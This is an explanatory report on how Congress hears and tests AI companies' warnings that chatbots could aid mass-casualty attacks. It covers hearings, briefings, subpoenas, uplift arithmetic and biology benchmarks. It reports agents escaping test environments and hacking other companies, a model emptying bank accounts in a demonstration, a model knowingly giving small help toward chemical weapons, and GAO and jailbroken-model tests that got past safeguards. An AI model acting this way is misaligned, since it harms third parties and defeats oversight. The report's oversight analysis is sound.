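# How Congress Hears and Acts on AI Companies' Warnings of Mass-Casualty Attacks

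## The attacks at issue and the means Congress has to learn about them

The leaders of several American AI companies, including Anthropic (which makes the chatbot Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), have told members of Congress that their own products could help someone kill a large number of people. SpaceXAI makes a fourth widely used chatbot, Grok. A legislator who hears such a warning has to decide whether to believe it and what to do about it. Her power to find out more depends on her committee, her rank on it and her party.

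### Attacks, misuse and safeguards

A mass-casualty attack is a deliberate act meant to kill or injure many people. The weapon may be biological (a pathogen or toxin), chemical, radiological (radioactive material spread without a nuclear explosion), nuclear or explosive. An attacker may also disable a service that lives depend on, such as a hospital's computers or a city's water treatment. A chatbot can explain things and write code, but it cannot buy a chemical or grow a culture. It can therefore contribute more to attacks that depend almost entirely on knowledge, such as attacks on computers.

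Misuse means that a person uses a model to do harm. For example, Google (2026) told the House Homeland Security Committee in June that criminals had used an AI model to help find and exploit a "zero-day", a software flaw that the vendor has not yet fixed, and planned to use the exploit against many victims at once. Google worked with the vendor to patch the flaw before they could, and called this the only confirmed case it had observed of an attacker developing such an exploit with AI. Such a scheme could be a mass-casualty attack if the flawed software ran ventilators, but not if it ran online shops, where victims would lose money.

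An AI agent acting without authority is a different problem from a person misusing AI. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using software tools, and it may do things that nobody asked for. An agent told to test one company's defences might break into another company's network along the way, even if no one involved is malicious. The two problems also need different remedies, since identity checks on customers don't stop an agent from exceeding its instructions. Lawmakers sometimes put both problems into one hearing or bill, and evidence of one can then be mistaken for evidence of the other.

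The companies in this report are frontier developers, meaning those that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document describing the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans a developer uses to try to stop harmful use. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding it for declining them. When the product is in use, filters (often smaller AI models) scan the user's question and the draft answer and can block either. The company also monitors many conversations for patterns that a single message would not reveal, and can then suspend the account. A nurse, a vaccine researcher and a poisoner may ask the same question, so safeguards strict enough to stop the poisoner can also turn away the other two. Safeguards can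 also be bypassed. In covert tests in spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, triggered the safeguards of all four chatbots they tested and then got past them, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Most of these measures require the developer to control users' access to the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. They cannot filter or monitor the use of copies that run on other people's computers, or ban the users, and a skilled user can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

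### Uplift

The measure that matters is uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete a harmful task with AI than with other sources. A frightening answer from a model does not show that the model makes an attack more likely, since the same answer may be in a library.

In an invented case, a hundred people with some college biology attempt a laboratory task using textbooks and a search engine, and 4 succeed. Of a hundred similar people who also have a chatbot, 10 succeed. The uplift is 10% − 4% = 6 percentage points, or 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 times as a ratio. Both figures are correct, and a witness can pick whichever suits the argument. A rise from 0.04% to 0.1% is also 2.5 times but adds only 6 successes in 10,000 attempts, while one from 60% to 66% is again 6 points but only 1.1 times. An aide who hears either figure needs to ask for the two success rates behind it and for a description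 of the people who took part, because a result for beginners may not hold for trained chemists.

An attack also has more than one stage. Suppose the laboratory task is one stage, and the person has a 1 in 10 chance of completing all the others, with or without a chatbot. If the stages are independent, his chance of completing the whole attack rises from 0.4% to 1%. The ratio is still 2.5, but the gain shrinks to 0.6 of a percentage point. If AI helped by the same ratio at two stages, the ratios would multiply to 6.25. So a company that has measured AI's effect on only one stage could overestimate or underestimate its effect on the whole attack.

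Uplift is also measured per attempt. The expected number of attacks depends on how many people try as well, and a developer's laboratory tests cannot measure how many will.

### Committees with a claim on the subject

No single committee of Congress owns AI. Seven have a strong claim on some part of this subject.

| Committee | Its claim |
|---|---|
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | The Department of Homeland Security, preparedness for attacks, the organisation of government |
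| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Interstate commerce, technology policy, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models |
| Senate Judiciary | Federal crimes, civil liability, oversight of the Justice Department and the FBI |
| Senate Intelligence | The intelligence agencies, and what they know about hostile states and terrorist groups |
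| House Homeland Security | The Department of Homeland Security, including its work on counterterrorism and on the security of infrastructure |
| House Energy and Commerce | Interstate commerce and public health |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | Civilian research and technical standards, including the agency that houses CAISI |

The House also has its own Judiciary and Intelligence committees, with claims much like those of their Senate counterparts.

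Committee jurisdictions overlap a great deal. A question about AI and pathogens could go to a health, security or science committee, and each would invite different witnesses. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which describes its jurisdiction as the broadest of any authorising committee in Congress, took up that question in December 2025 at an oversight subcommittee hearing on biosecurity and AI. The subcommittee's chairman, John Joyce, a physician, asked whether current safeguards and reporting systems were adequate, according to the committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025). Google's account of the zero-day went to a different House committee six months later, so a member who wants the whole picture has to gather it from several committees.

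### Hearings, briefings, letters, subpoenas and GAO requests

Congress investigates partly to see that existing laws work as intended. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) puts this purpose first. Congress may also investigate to learn whether a new law is needed, which better describes most of its work on AI companies.

The chair of a committee or subcommittee decides whether to hold a hearing, what it will cover, and which witnesses to invite. Under the rules of both chambers, the minority can call its own witnesses for at least one day of a hearing if most of its members on the committee ask. Witnesses can decline an invitation to testify, though an executive who does so publicly draws criticism.

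A closed briefing is a meeting between lawmakers and witnesses that leaves no public record. Any member can ask a company for one. If the content is classified, the briefing must take place in a secure room and aides need security clearances to attend, which excludes many of the people who would later draft a bill. Unclassified briefings can also be closed, and a company may want this to protect its commercial secrets.

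Any member can also write to a company and ask for documents or answers. *The Power to Investigate*, a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn for companies that receive such requests, says that replying is legally voluntary unless the request comes with a subpoena. The same is true of interviews, which committee staff conduct in private and usually without an oath. Staff may still use what they learn in later hearings and public reports.

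A subpoena is a committee's order to testify or hand over documents, and a member acting alone cannot issue one. In most House committees the chair can issue a subpoena without a vote, while Senate committees more often require a committee vote or the consent of the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025) describes the differences by committee. The House adopted its current rules on 3 January 2025 for a two-year Congress, so an aide planning a subpoena for 2027 should wait for the new ones.

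Enforcing a subpoena can take months, which is a long time when a developer may release several models in a year. If a witness defies a subpoena, the full chamber can vote to hold the witness in contempt and refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute. Either chamber may instead go to court to enforce the subpoena, and a statute provides for such suits by the Senate but not by the House.

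The remaining option is to request work from GAO, which the minority can also do. GAO's *The Report Process* limits requests to congressional committees, subcommittees and members. GAO's Congressional Protocols, last updated in 2017, give first priority to mandates that Congress writes into statutes or committee reports, second to requests from chamber and committee leaders, including ranking members, and third to requests from individual members. GAO generally accepts or declines a request within 10 business days, but a long backlog may delay the start of the work. The requester can withhold the finished report from the public for up to 30 days, but mandated reports become public immediately.

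GAO has limited access to information held by private AI companies. The law requires federal agencies to give it information. When GAO weighs a request, it considers whether the activity receives federal money or operates under a federal law, and a private company's unpublished safety tests may do neither. GAO has full rights of access when it audits CAISI, but its access to a frontier developer is closer to an ordinary customer's. The covert test worked within that limit because investigators used products that anyone can use. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) described the test as something of a departure from GAO's usual reviews of government functions. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reported that Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested the work while in the minority,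 as ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee.

### When a false statement is a crime

Three federal statutes punish lying to Congress or obstructing its inquiries. The perjury statute (18 U.S.C. § 1621) applies only to witnesses under oath. The false-statements law (§ 1001) applies even without an oath, and Gibson Dunn warns its clients that lying to congressional staff in an informal interview can be a felony. The obstruction law (§ 1505) covers corrupt attempts to impede a congressional inquiry, for instance by withholding or destroying documents.

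Apart from administrative matters such as claims for payment, the false-statements law covers statements to Congress only in an investigation or review under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress. A company's reply to a letter from one member, with no committee behind it, may not be covered. An aide who wants the law to apply would do well to have the committee chair open an inquiry first and to mention the inquiry in the letter.

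All three offences also depend on the speaker's state of mind. If a chief executive tells a committee that AI "could" help terrorists kill thousands, he is making a forecast, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that he knew it was false. If he says that his company tested a model on a given date with a given result, documents can confirm or refute his claim. The threat of prosecution therefore does little to deter exaggeration in broad warnings, but it gives witnesses a reason to be truthful when a committee asks specific questions.

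### Who controls Congress

In early December 2026 Republicans control both chambers. They went into the November elections with 53 Senate seats to the Democrats' 47, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). Democrats took nine Republican-held seats and will have a 56–44 majority, KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) reported. They also won the House, with at least 259 of its 435 seats. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) cited that figure from a 25 November tally, when a few races were still open, so the total may change slightly.

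The handover comes on 3 January 2027, though one Senate seat could change hands earlier. Ohio's Republican senator, Jon Husted, leaves office on 15 December, and Brown (2026) explained in *Answering your questions* that he could take the seat then if the Senate is still in session. That would cut the Republican majority to 52–48 for the last days of the year, but Republicans would still chair the committees.

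Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer as majority leader for the new Congress on 1 December, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). House Democrats have nominated Hakeem Jeffries for speaker. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that Hassan is to chair the Senate Homeland Security committee and is already preparing hearings on AI.

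Democrats will then set the hearing schedule in every committee and hold the subpoena power, subject to each committee's rules. Enacting a law is harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can still veto them. Republicans will still be able to write letters, ask for briefings and send requests to GAO, as Democrats can now. In the House, any subpoena a Republican chair has issued lapses when the old Congress ends, and a Democratic successor who wants the documents will have to issue a new one.

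## Choosing how to hear from the companies

When the next committee chairs take over in January, AI companies will already be talking to Congress, often in private. A company can warn lawmakers of a mass-casualty attack through a public hearing, a closed briefing, a live demonstration, a private visit by its chief executive or a written reply to a letter. Companies usually say more in private, but outsiders can check only what companies say in public or put in writing. The table compares the five forms as Congress normally uses them.

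| Form | Who attends | Oath and record | What the company can disclose | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Committee members, invited witnesses, press and public | The chair can swear witnesses in; video and transcript | Test results and past incidents, but no attack methods, classified facts or trade secrets | Short turns leave little time for follow-up, and witnesses retreat into generalities |
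| Closed briefing | Members or aides whom the host admits, and company staff | Usually no oath; no public record | Trade secrets, and classified facts if the room is secure | Nobody outside can check the claims, and those inside often cannot repeat them |
| Live demonstration | Usually the same people as a closed briefing | Usually no oath; often no copy of what the model produced | The model's behaviour on tasks the company picks | A striking example takes the place of a measurement |
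| Private visit by a chief executive | One or a few members, often leaders or chairs | No oath; no record beyond an aide's notes | Whatever the executive chooses | No technical expert is present to object, and other members never learn what he said |
| Written answers | The letter's signatories, and the company's lawyers and staff | Usually no oath; the reply is the record | Exact figures, dates and documents | Replies take weeks, and lawyers can answer a broad question with a broad assurance |

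### Public hearings

On 17 December 2025, two House committees each took up part of the subject. At the Energy and Commerce subcommittee's hearing on AI and biology, Russ Fulcher of Idaho asked which parts of an executive order from May could stop an attack. Dr Pannu, a witness, pointed to the order's call for Congress to make synthesis screening mandatory. Diana Harshbarger of Tennessee asked whether any early signs could reveal AI-enabled biological misuse, and Dan Crenshaw of Texas asked how AI could help the defenders. Another witness, Mr McKnight, answered both by describing software that reads the DNA in a sample, such as one taken at an airport, and estimates whether someone has engineered the organism.

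The House Committee on Energy and Commerce published these exchanges as highlights. All three questioners were Republicans and the page comes from the majority's side of the committee, so an aide who wants to know what Democrats asked would need to watch the video. The answers would help someone design a biodefence programme but contain little about any chatbot, because none of the published questions was about what a particular model could do or how much more help it gave than a search engine. To test a company's warning, a chair has to invite someone who knows the company's test results and ask for those results.

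The House Homeland Security Committee did invite frontier developers that day. Executives from Anthropic and Google appeared with others from Quantum Xchange, an encryption company, and Seven Hill Ventures, an investment firm, according to Kommersant's *Axios*, a Russian summary of the American outlet's reporting. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude in a hacking campaign against companies and government agencies. The committee described the hearing more broadly, as an examination of how new technologies could serve defence, how foreign adversaries could exploit them and what limits to place on sharing them abroad (cited in Thomas, 2026, *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit*). The agenda also included quantum computing and cloud security, which left less time to discuss Claude.

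Espionage is also an imperfect guide to mass-casualty attacks. A spy who breaks into a water company may want to copy its files and leave unnoticed. Someone who wants to poison its customers needs the same access but must also defeat the plant's safety equipment. Testimony about the spy's intrusion is therefore relevant only to the first step of a poisoning, the break-in.

The Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee came back to the subject on 4 June 2026. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs it, had the four witnesses raise their right hands and swear to tell the truth, which brought their testimony under the perjury statute. Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, published a transcript, with a warning to check the video before quoting from it. The witnesses were:

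- Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group
- Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading frontier developers founded and the industry supports
- Jack Cable, chief executive of Corridor, a software security company
- Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group

Ogles opened by saying that frontier models could find and exploit unknown software flaws at machine speed. Without the right safeguards, he said, the same models could help someone through the hardest steps of building a biological weapon, and a foreign adversary could copy an American model and strip the safeguards out. The panel was much better suited to his claim about software than to his claim about biological weapons. Google could cite the zero-day exploit, whose vendor and patch others could in principle confirm, but nobody on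 the panel was there as a biologist.

Another drawback of the choice of witnesses was that the head of an industry body can describe what its members generally do but cannot answer for one company's test results. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had its own witness that day, so lawmakers with a question about ChatGPT or Claude could ask only Meserole.

Time is short at any hearing. Joyce had five minutes to summarise her statement, and House members normally get five minutes each for questions and answers together. A witness can use up much of a member's five minutes restating company policy. House rules have let a committee give chosen members or its staff longer to question a witness, up to an hour in total, split equally between the parties. If the new House keeps that rule, a chair planning a technical hearing should use it. Members can also send a witness written questions afterwards, and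 the answers go into the hearing record.

That record stays useful for years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon but posed a "medium-term" risk, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI*. Any member can still question him about that testimony.

### Closed briefings and closed hearings

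The closed format for AI companies dates from the autumn of 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, convened nine "AI Insight Forums" for senators. At the first, on 13 September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and other executives met labour leaders and critics of the industry. Schumer moderated and the senators mostly listened. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, objected to keeping the public out. The forums gave many senators their first long exposure to the subject, but there is no public transcript that would let people check the executives' predictions. Schumer will lead the majority again in January and could revive the format.

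The House Homeland Security Committee made the most visible use of closed meetings in 2026. Its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, held private roundtables with technology companies. On 18 March Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, met committee members from both parties. Thomas reported that they discussed how a rival can copy an advanced AI system and how sensitive technology crosses borders, and spoke only briefly about Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

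On 23 April OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee's staff in separate classified sessions on what their newest models meant for the security of critical infrastructure, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026), which relayed an Axios report. Anthropic had kept one of these models, Mythos Preview, from general release because it feared the damage the model could do by exploiting security flaws. OpenAI was releasing its own cyber model in tiers. Competitors will not reveal much in front of each other, and separate sessions also let the staff put the same question to both companies and compare the answers.

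Most of what the public knows about these meetings comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. They described topics, and an aide called the April sessions "proactive engagement" with the companies. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies gave figures or general warnings. A member who attended a closed briefing and wants to cite it in support of a bill can only say that she heard something alarming and ask her colleagues to trust her.

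An aide can reduce the problem with a follow-up letter. During an unclassified briefing, he writes down each factual claim. The next day he sends the company the list and asks it to confirm or correct each claim in a form the committee can share. After a classified session, he would have to leave his notes in the secure room and ask for an unclassified version of the main claims. A company that stands by its claims loses little by agreeing. If a company refuses, the committee learns which claims it would rather not defend in writing.

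A committee can also vote to close a formal hearing. A closed hearing, unlike a briefing, allows sworn testimony and a transcript, which stays confidential unless the committee votes to release it. Closed and public hearings can be held close together. In the first week of December, lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, once in private and once in public about a separate matter, suspected Chinese espionage. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), he did little to ease their concerns. Still, holding both kinds of hearing suits warnings about attacks, because the company can give the dangerous or secret details under oath behind closed doors and the public session can then cover everything else.

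### Live demonstrations

In the same week as the April briefings, members of Congress watched a demonstration of how "jailbroken" models, which have been altered to get around their safeguards, could help with school shootings or bombings. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, said afterwards that what he had seen from a short time typing in questions was "very scary", Anews reported. He wanted Congress and the executive branch to work with the companies on guardrails.

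Two months later Garbarino described another closed demonstration to Punchbowl News, a Washington newsletter. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026) relayed his account on 26 June. He said Anthropic told its model Claude Mythos to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty the accounts, and the model did it. The model could also fix the flaw. In another part of the session, a model took 30 seconds to produce a detailed plan for kidnapping a lawmaker. Raw Story credited that plan to Anthropic's model too, but the Punchbowl sentence it quoted attributes it to "one unspecified model". Garbarino guessed that 95% of his colleagues did not understand what was going on.

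The bank case is the better evidence because the model carried out a task and the people watching could see whether the money moved. It proves less if the target was a mock bank with one flaw and no security team, which is far easier to attack than a real one. Garbarino did not make clear in his published remarks which it was.

The kidnap plan is weaker evidence. The model wrote it in thirty seconds, but that speed doesn't show whether the plan would work. It may have relied on an old address or assumed that a guard would be absent, and most members of Congress could not tell. The Capitol Police, who protect them, could have assessed it. A kidnapping is also not a mass-casualty attack. Garbarino did mention attacks that could cause mass casualties, such as someone at home raising the chlorine in a town's water supply, but he described them as fears, and Raw Story reported no demonstration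 of them.

Companies can also choose which results to demonstrate. If a model completes a task in only 1 attempt out of 10 and the company tries it 20 times before the meeting, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A recording of that success would look the same as a recording of a model that succeeds every time. A live run prevents the company from choosing among past attempts, but the company will still have picked a task on which its model does well.

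Even so, a member who has never watched an AI agent work may learn more from a demonstration than from a long system card. After seeing one, Garbarino was able to explain to a reporter why a model that acts is more dangerous than one that explains. A committee can make a demonstration more informative by having its own experts write some of the tasks and keep them from the company until that day. The tasks need not involve weapons, because a harmless laboratory problem of similar difficulty would show how reliable the model is without producing anything the committee would then have to secure.

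### Private visits by chief executives

Altman met White House officials and lawmakers on 3 June 2026 to discuss OpenAI's proposal for stricter requirements on AI developers, Mail.ru reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. He had also signed a letter with rival executives asking Congress to act on biological weapons, which Semafor covered in *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. Mail.ru does not name the lawmakers he met, so other members could not ask them what he had said or compare it with what he told the White House.

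Altman returned to Washington in late July to describe OpenAI's coming models to the administration and lawmakers, a visit announced in Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). By then OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had escaped containment during a test. The meetings were closed, but reporters found him on Capitol Hill, and one asked whether OpenAI might have hacked other systems. "I mean there could be, yeah," he replied, according to The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. Asked whether the company was looking into those systems, he said "Thank you" and moved on.

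So the public learned of a possible further breach from a question asked in passing to Altman, who could have walked away from the next one. A witness at a committee hearing would have found it harder to leave. The members who met Altman that week may have heard a full answer, but no record exists to show whether they did.

The contacts reached the House leadership on September 29, when Speaker Mike Johnson joined President Trump and AI executives for a meeting at the White House and appeared before the press beside Huang, Musk and Zuckerberg. Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Also in September, the heads of six companies, including Altman and Amodei, signed a voluntary accord with Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors, the Associated Press reported.

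Anthropic's representatives took a draft bill on the safety of frontier models to Capitol Hill in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report on a Politico story, cites three people with knowledge of the effort but does not name the lawmakers. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the draft reflected a policy framework Anthropic had already published. In such a meeting, a member hears the warning and the company's preferred remedy together. She should ask for the text and share it with people outside the meeting, including the company's competitors, who will quickly notice any clause that favours the company that wrote it.

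By late October some lawmakers had tired of the executives. Report.az's *Axios* (2026), a summary of another Axios story, describes complaints in Congress and the White House that company leaders alternate between promising prosperity and predicting catastrophe. The critics also accused Anthropic of withholding information about incidents in which AI models had affected government websites. These complaints are anonymous, and Anthropic had reason to be careful during several investigations. If the complaints are right, a year of private contact had still not given Congress facts it clearly needed.

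Outside researchers had access as well as executives. Senator Bernie Sanders scheduled a private briefing for 16 September with researchers including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, as Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

### Written answers

Letters are slow, but a member of Congress can use one to ask for a specific number and keep the written answer. In August 2026, 51 House Democrats signed one letter to OpenAI and another to Anthropic asking how the companies' agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, and they also called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Those letters were about agents acting without authority, but members can also use letters to ask about misuse.

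A letter with 51 signatures is still not a committee inquiry, so the signatories could not compel a reply, and the false-statements law may not cover a reply. From January, a Democratic chair can send the same questions again as part of a formal inquiry.

Wording matters more in a letter than at a hearing, because a follow-up question costs another few weeks. "Are your safeguards adequate?" invites a page of reassurance. An aide might instead ask:

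- On which dates since 1 January did the company test whether its current model helps people without laboratory training complete a biological task?
- How many people took part, with the model and without it?
- How many in each group succeeded?
- Which results did the company leave out of the system card, and why?

A company may decline to answer some of these questions, but a chair can cite the written refusal when she asks her committee to support a subpoena.

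Lawmakers sometimes write letters mainly to state a position, and ask for little. In October, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei accusing him of an "alarmist approach" to AI (Stan, 2026, *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*).

### What a subpoena threat changed in New York

The clearest recent test of forcing AI companies to testify came from a city council. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI as a committee of the whole, a format it rarely uses. Meta confirmed in late September that it would take part. Speaker Julie Menin said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them (CNBC report republished by Ya Libnan, 2026). The council subpoenaed Musk's SpaceX, requiring him or another representative of SpaceXAI to testify. Nobody from the company came, and Menin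 said the council would go to court.

Menin is the only source for the claim that the threat brought the three companies in, and public anger might have brought them in anyway. If she is right, the threat helped the council get four of the five companies to testify in person under oath, but none sent its chief executive. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads its Frontier Red Team, and OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations. Google and Meta sent policy directors.

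For some purposes Graham was a better witness than Amodei would have been. A red team attacks its own company's product to find weaknesses, so its head should know what the tests found. A policy director asked about the same tests may have to check with colleagues before answering. A committee that drafts a subpoena, or a letter threatening one, should therefore name the person who knows what it wants to learn, or specify what the witness must know. The demand to SpaceX allowed any representative of the unit, so the company could have complied fully by sending another policy director.

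The oath improved attendance more than it improved the answers. Menin grew frustrated that the companies did not reply directly, including to a question about who is legally liable when a model causes a death. She concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk of a catastrophe and called the answers "troubling at best". But the companies may have been answering that question truthfully, since they cannot measure how many people will attempt an attack. A question about something they had measured would have been harder to avoid.

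The council also heard from people who had recently left Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reported that they described a reckless culture, while the company panel said it was intensely focused on safety. Much of the former employees' testimony was about people losing control of AI systems, so it bears only indirectly on whether a terrorist could use one. Hearing both groups on the same day still let council members question each about the other's account. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants the public to hear directly from worried staff at the companies, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Current employees would know more recent facts than former ones, but would risk more by sharing them.

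A House chair can make a similar threat with at least as much force, since in most committees she can sign the subpoena alone. She should expect a similar result, with most companies attending and the one that refuses not changing its mind before the hearing ends.

### Questions to ask about a demonstration

A warning in any form often rests on something a model did in front of an audience or in a company's laboratory. Four questions help a member judge how much that behavior proves. An aide can send them before the meeting so that nobody can claim they were unexpected.

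**Which version of which model?** Companies often revise their products and may keep the same name. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reported that, after GAO published its covert test of four chatbots, an OpenAI spokesperson said the investigators had used an older version of ChatGPT and the company had since made considerable safety improvements. That may be correct, but checking it requires repeating the test on the newer version. A member should ask for the exact version, the date of the run, and whether the public can use that model today. If it is unreleased, she should ask who has access to it. Punchbowl's report of Garbarino's kidnap plan does not answer this first question.

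**Were the safeguards on or off?** The company may have switched off the filters or used a copy of the model that it never trained to refuse. Someone may also have tricked the ordinary product into answering, in which case the member needs to know how much time and skill that took. If the ordinary product gives a dangerous answer, any customer could be a threat. A dangerous answer from a copy without safeguards points to a threat from thieves, insiders and anyone who can download a model's weights, and stricter filters on the public chatbot would not stop them. The simplest check is for the company to run the same request with the safeguards on and then off while the members watch.

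A demonstration shows the audience what a person can do with AI, but not what the same person could do without it. A company that has measured uplift can provide the success rates for both. If no such study exists, a qualified expert can make a rough comparison by spending the same amount of time on the same question with a search engine, then reporting how much of the model's answer was already easy to find. Comparison with an older model is also useful, because it shows whether the danger is new or the company has only now chosen to talk about it.

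**Who checked the result?** A plan or laboratory protocol can read well and still fail, so the person who checks it needs expertise in that kind of attack, access to everything the model produced and no financial tie to the company. For biology or explosives, the checker may be a government laboratory. For a cyberattack, it may be an engineer who runs the sort of system the model reportedly broke into. The checker should also learn how many attempts the company made before the one it showed. If the company did all the checking itself, the member should ask it to keep the complete logs and let CAISI or another outside expert read them before she repeats the claim to her colleagues.

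## Checking company claims about biological and cyber attacks

Once a company has put a claim on the record, an aide has to find out what kind of evidence supports it. Four kinds are common. In a knowledge test, a model answers written questions. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get the most dangerous help they can from the model. Trials with novices compare people who can use the model with similar people who cannot. Companies also report misuse they have seen on their own services. Each kind of evidence is generally closer to a real attack than the one before it, but also scarcer, and outsiders can check very little of what companies report about their own customers.

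### The claim that AI outperforms virologists

A member of Congress is likely to hear that AI models outperform virologists with PhDs. The claim dates from April 2025, when researchers from the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab, the Brazilian university UFABC and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, released the Virology Capabilities Test. The OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, states the finding in nearly the same words.

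The test consists of questions about how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. TIME reported that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, o3 did better than 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties. The claim is therefore accurate about test scores. But o3 got more than half the questions wrong, and a novice following a wrong answer may not recognise the error.

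The virology test also covers less than the claim suggests. It excludes explicitly hazardous material, and 172 of its 279 questions require the model to read an image. Some developers skip the image questions. Reflection, an AI company, skipped them when testing its new model, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert average of 21.1% on the remaining 107. Two companies' scores on the test may therefore be based on different sets of questions.

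*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) evaluated 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology tests. The best score on the text-only virology questions more than quadrupled over that period. Reflection's report also covers a newer test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because they could be used as weapons.

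High scores have made biology tests less useful for judging a company's warning. When models scored below experts, a company could cite the gap as evidence that its product was not dangerous. METR argues that companies can no longer do this, because models now beat experts on most biology tests. A high score neither shows nor rules out that a model would help an attacker succeed.

### Practical tasks and expert red-teaming

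Some newer tests have a model do practical work instead of answering questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents some of the practical tasks involved in assembling viral DNA. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares the agents with PhD biologists who had at least a year's experience in molecular biology and two years' experience in coding. The best models matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures, but results were more mixed on tasks that needed creativity. The researchers also had an OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, write and run a protocol on a liquid-handling laboratory robot, and the robot assembled the DNA.

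In expert red-teaming, a specialist such as a biologist might spend days pressing a model for help and then judge how good the help was. This can show the most a model will do for a skilled user. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do for a beginner, because the expert already knows which questions to ask and which answers to throw away.

Red-teaming can also show that a model is willing to help without showing that its help is very useful. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that in certain computer-use tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help towards developing chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). An aide would need a chemist to judge whether that help mattered. GAO's covert test, which produced results on explosives and the power grid, is likewise better evidence about safeguards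 than about how much a model would help an attacker.

Measuring uplift requires a comparison group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the studies that have used human participants (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In 2024, a study of 15 red teams found no significant difference between teams that had a chatbot and the web and teams that had only the web. Anthropic also found none that year in a trial with 30 experts. By 2025, participants in a trial of newer Anthropic models scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

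In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with a model's help, against 0.37 with the internet alone. The graders found none of the plans fully workable. The ratio of the two scores is about 1.7, compared with 2.53 for the older Opus 4. The lower ratio doesn't mean Mythos Preview is less dangerous, because the participants, the exercise and the scoring all affect it, and a group that does well without AI has less room to improve.

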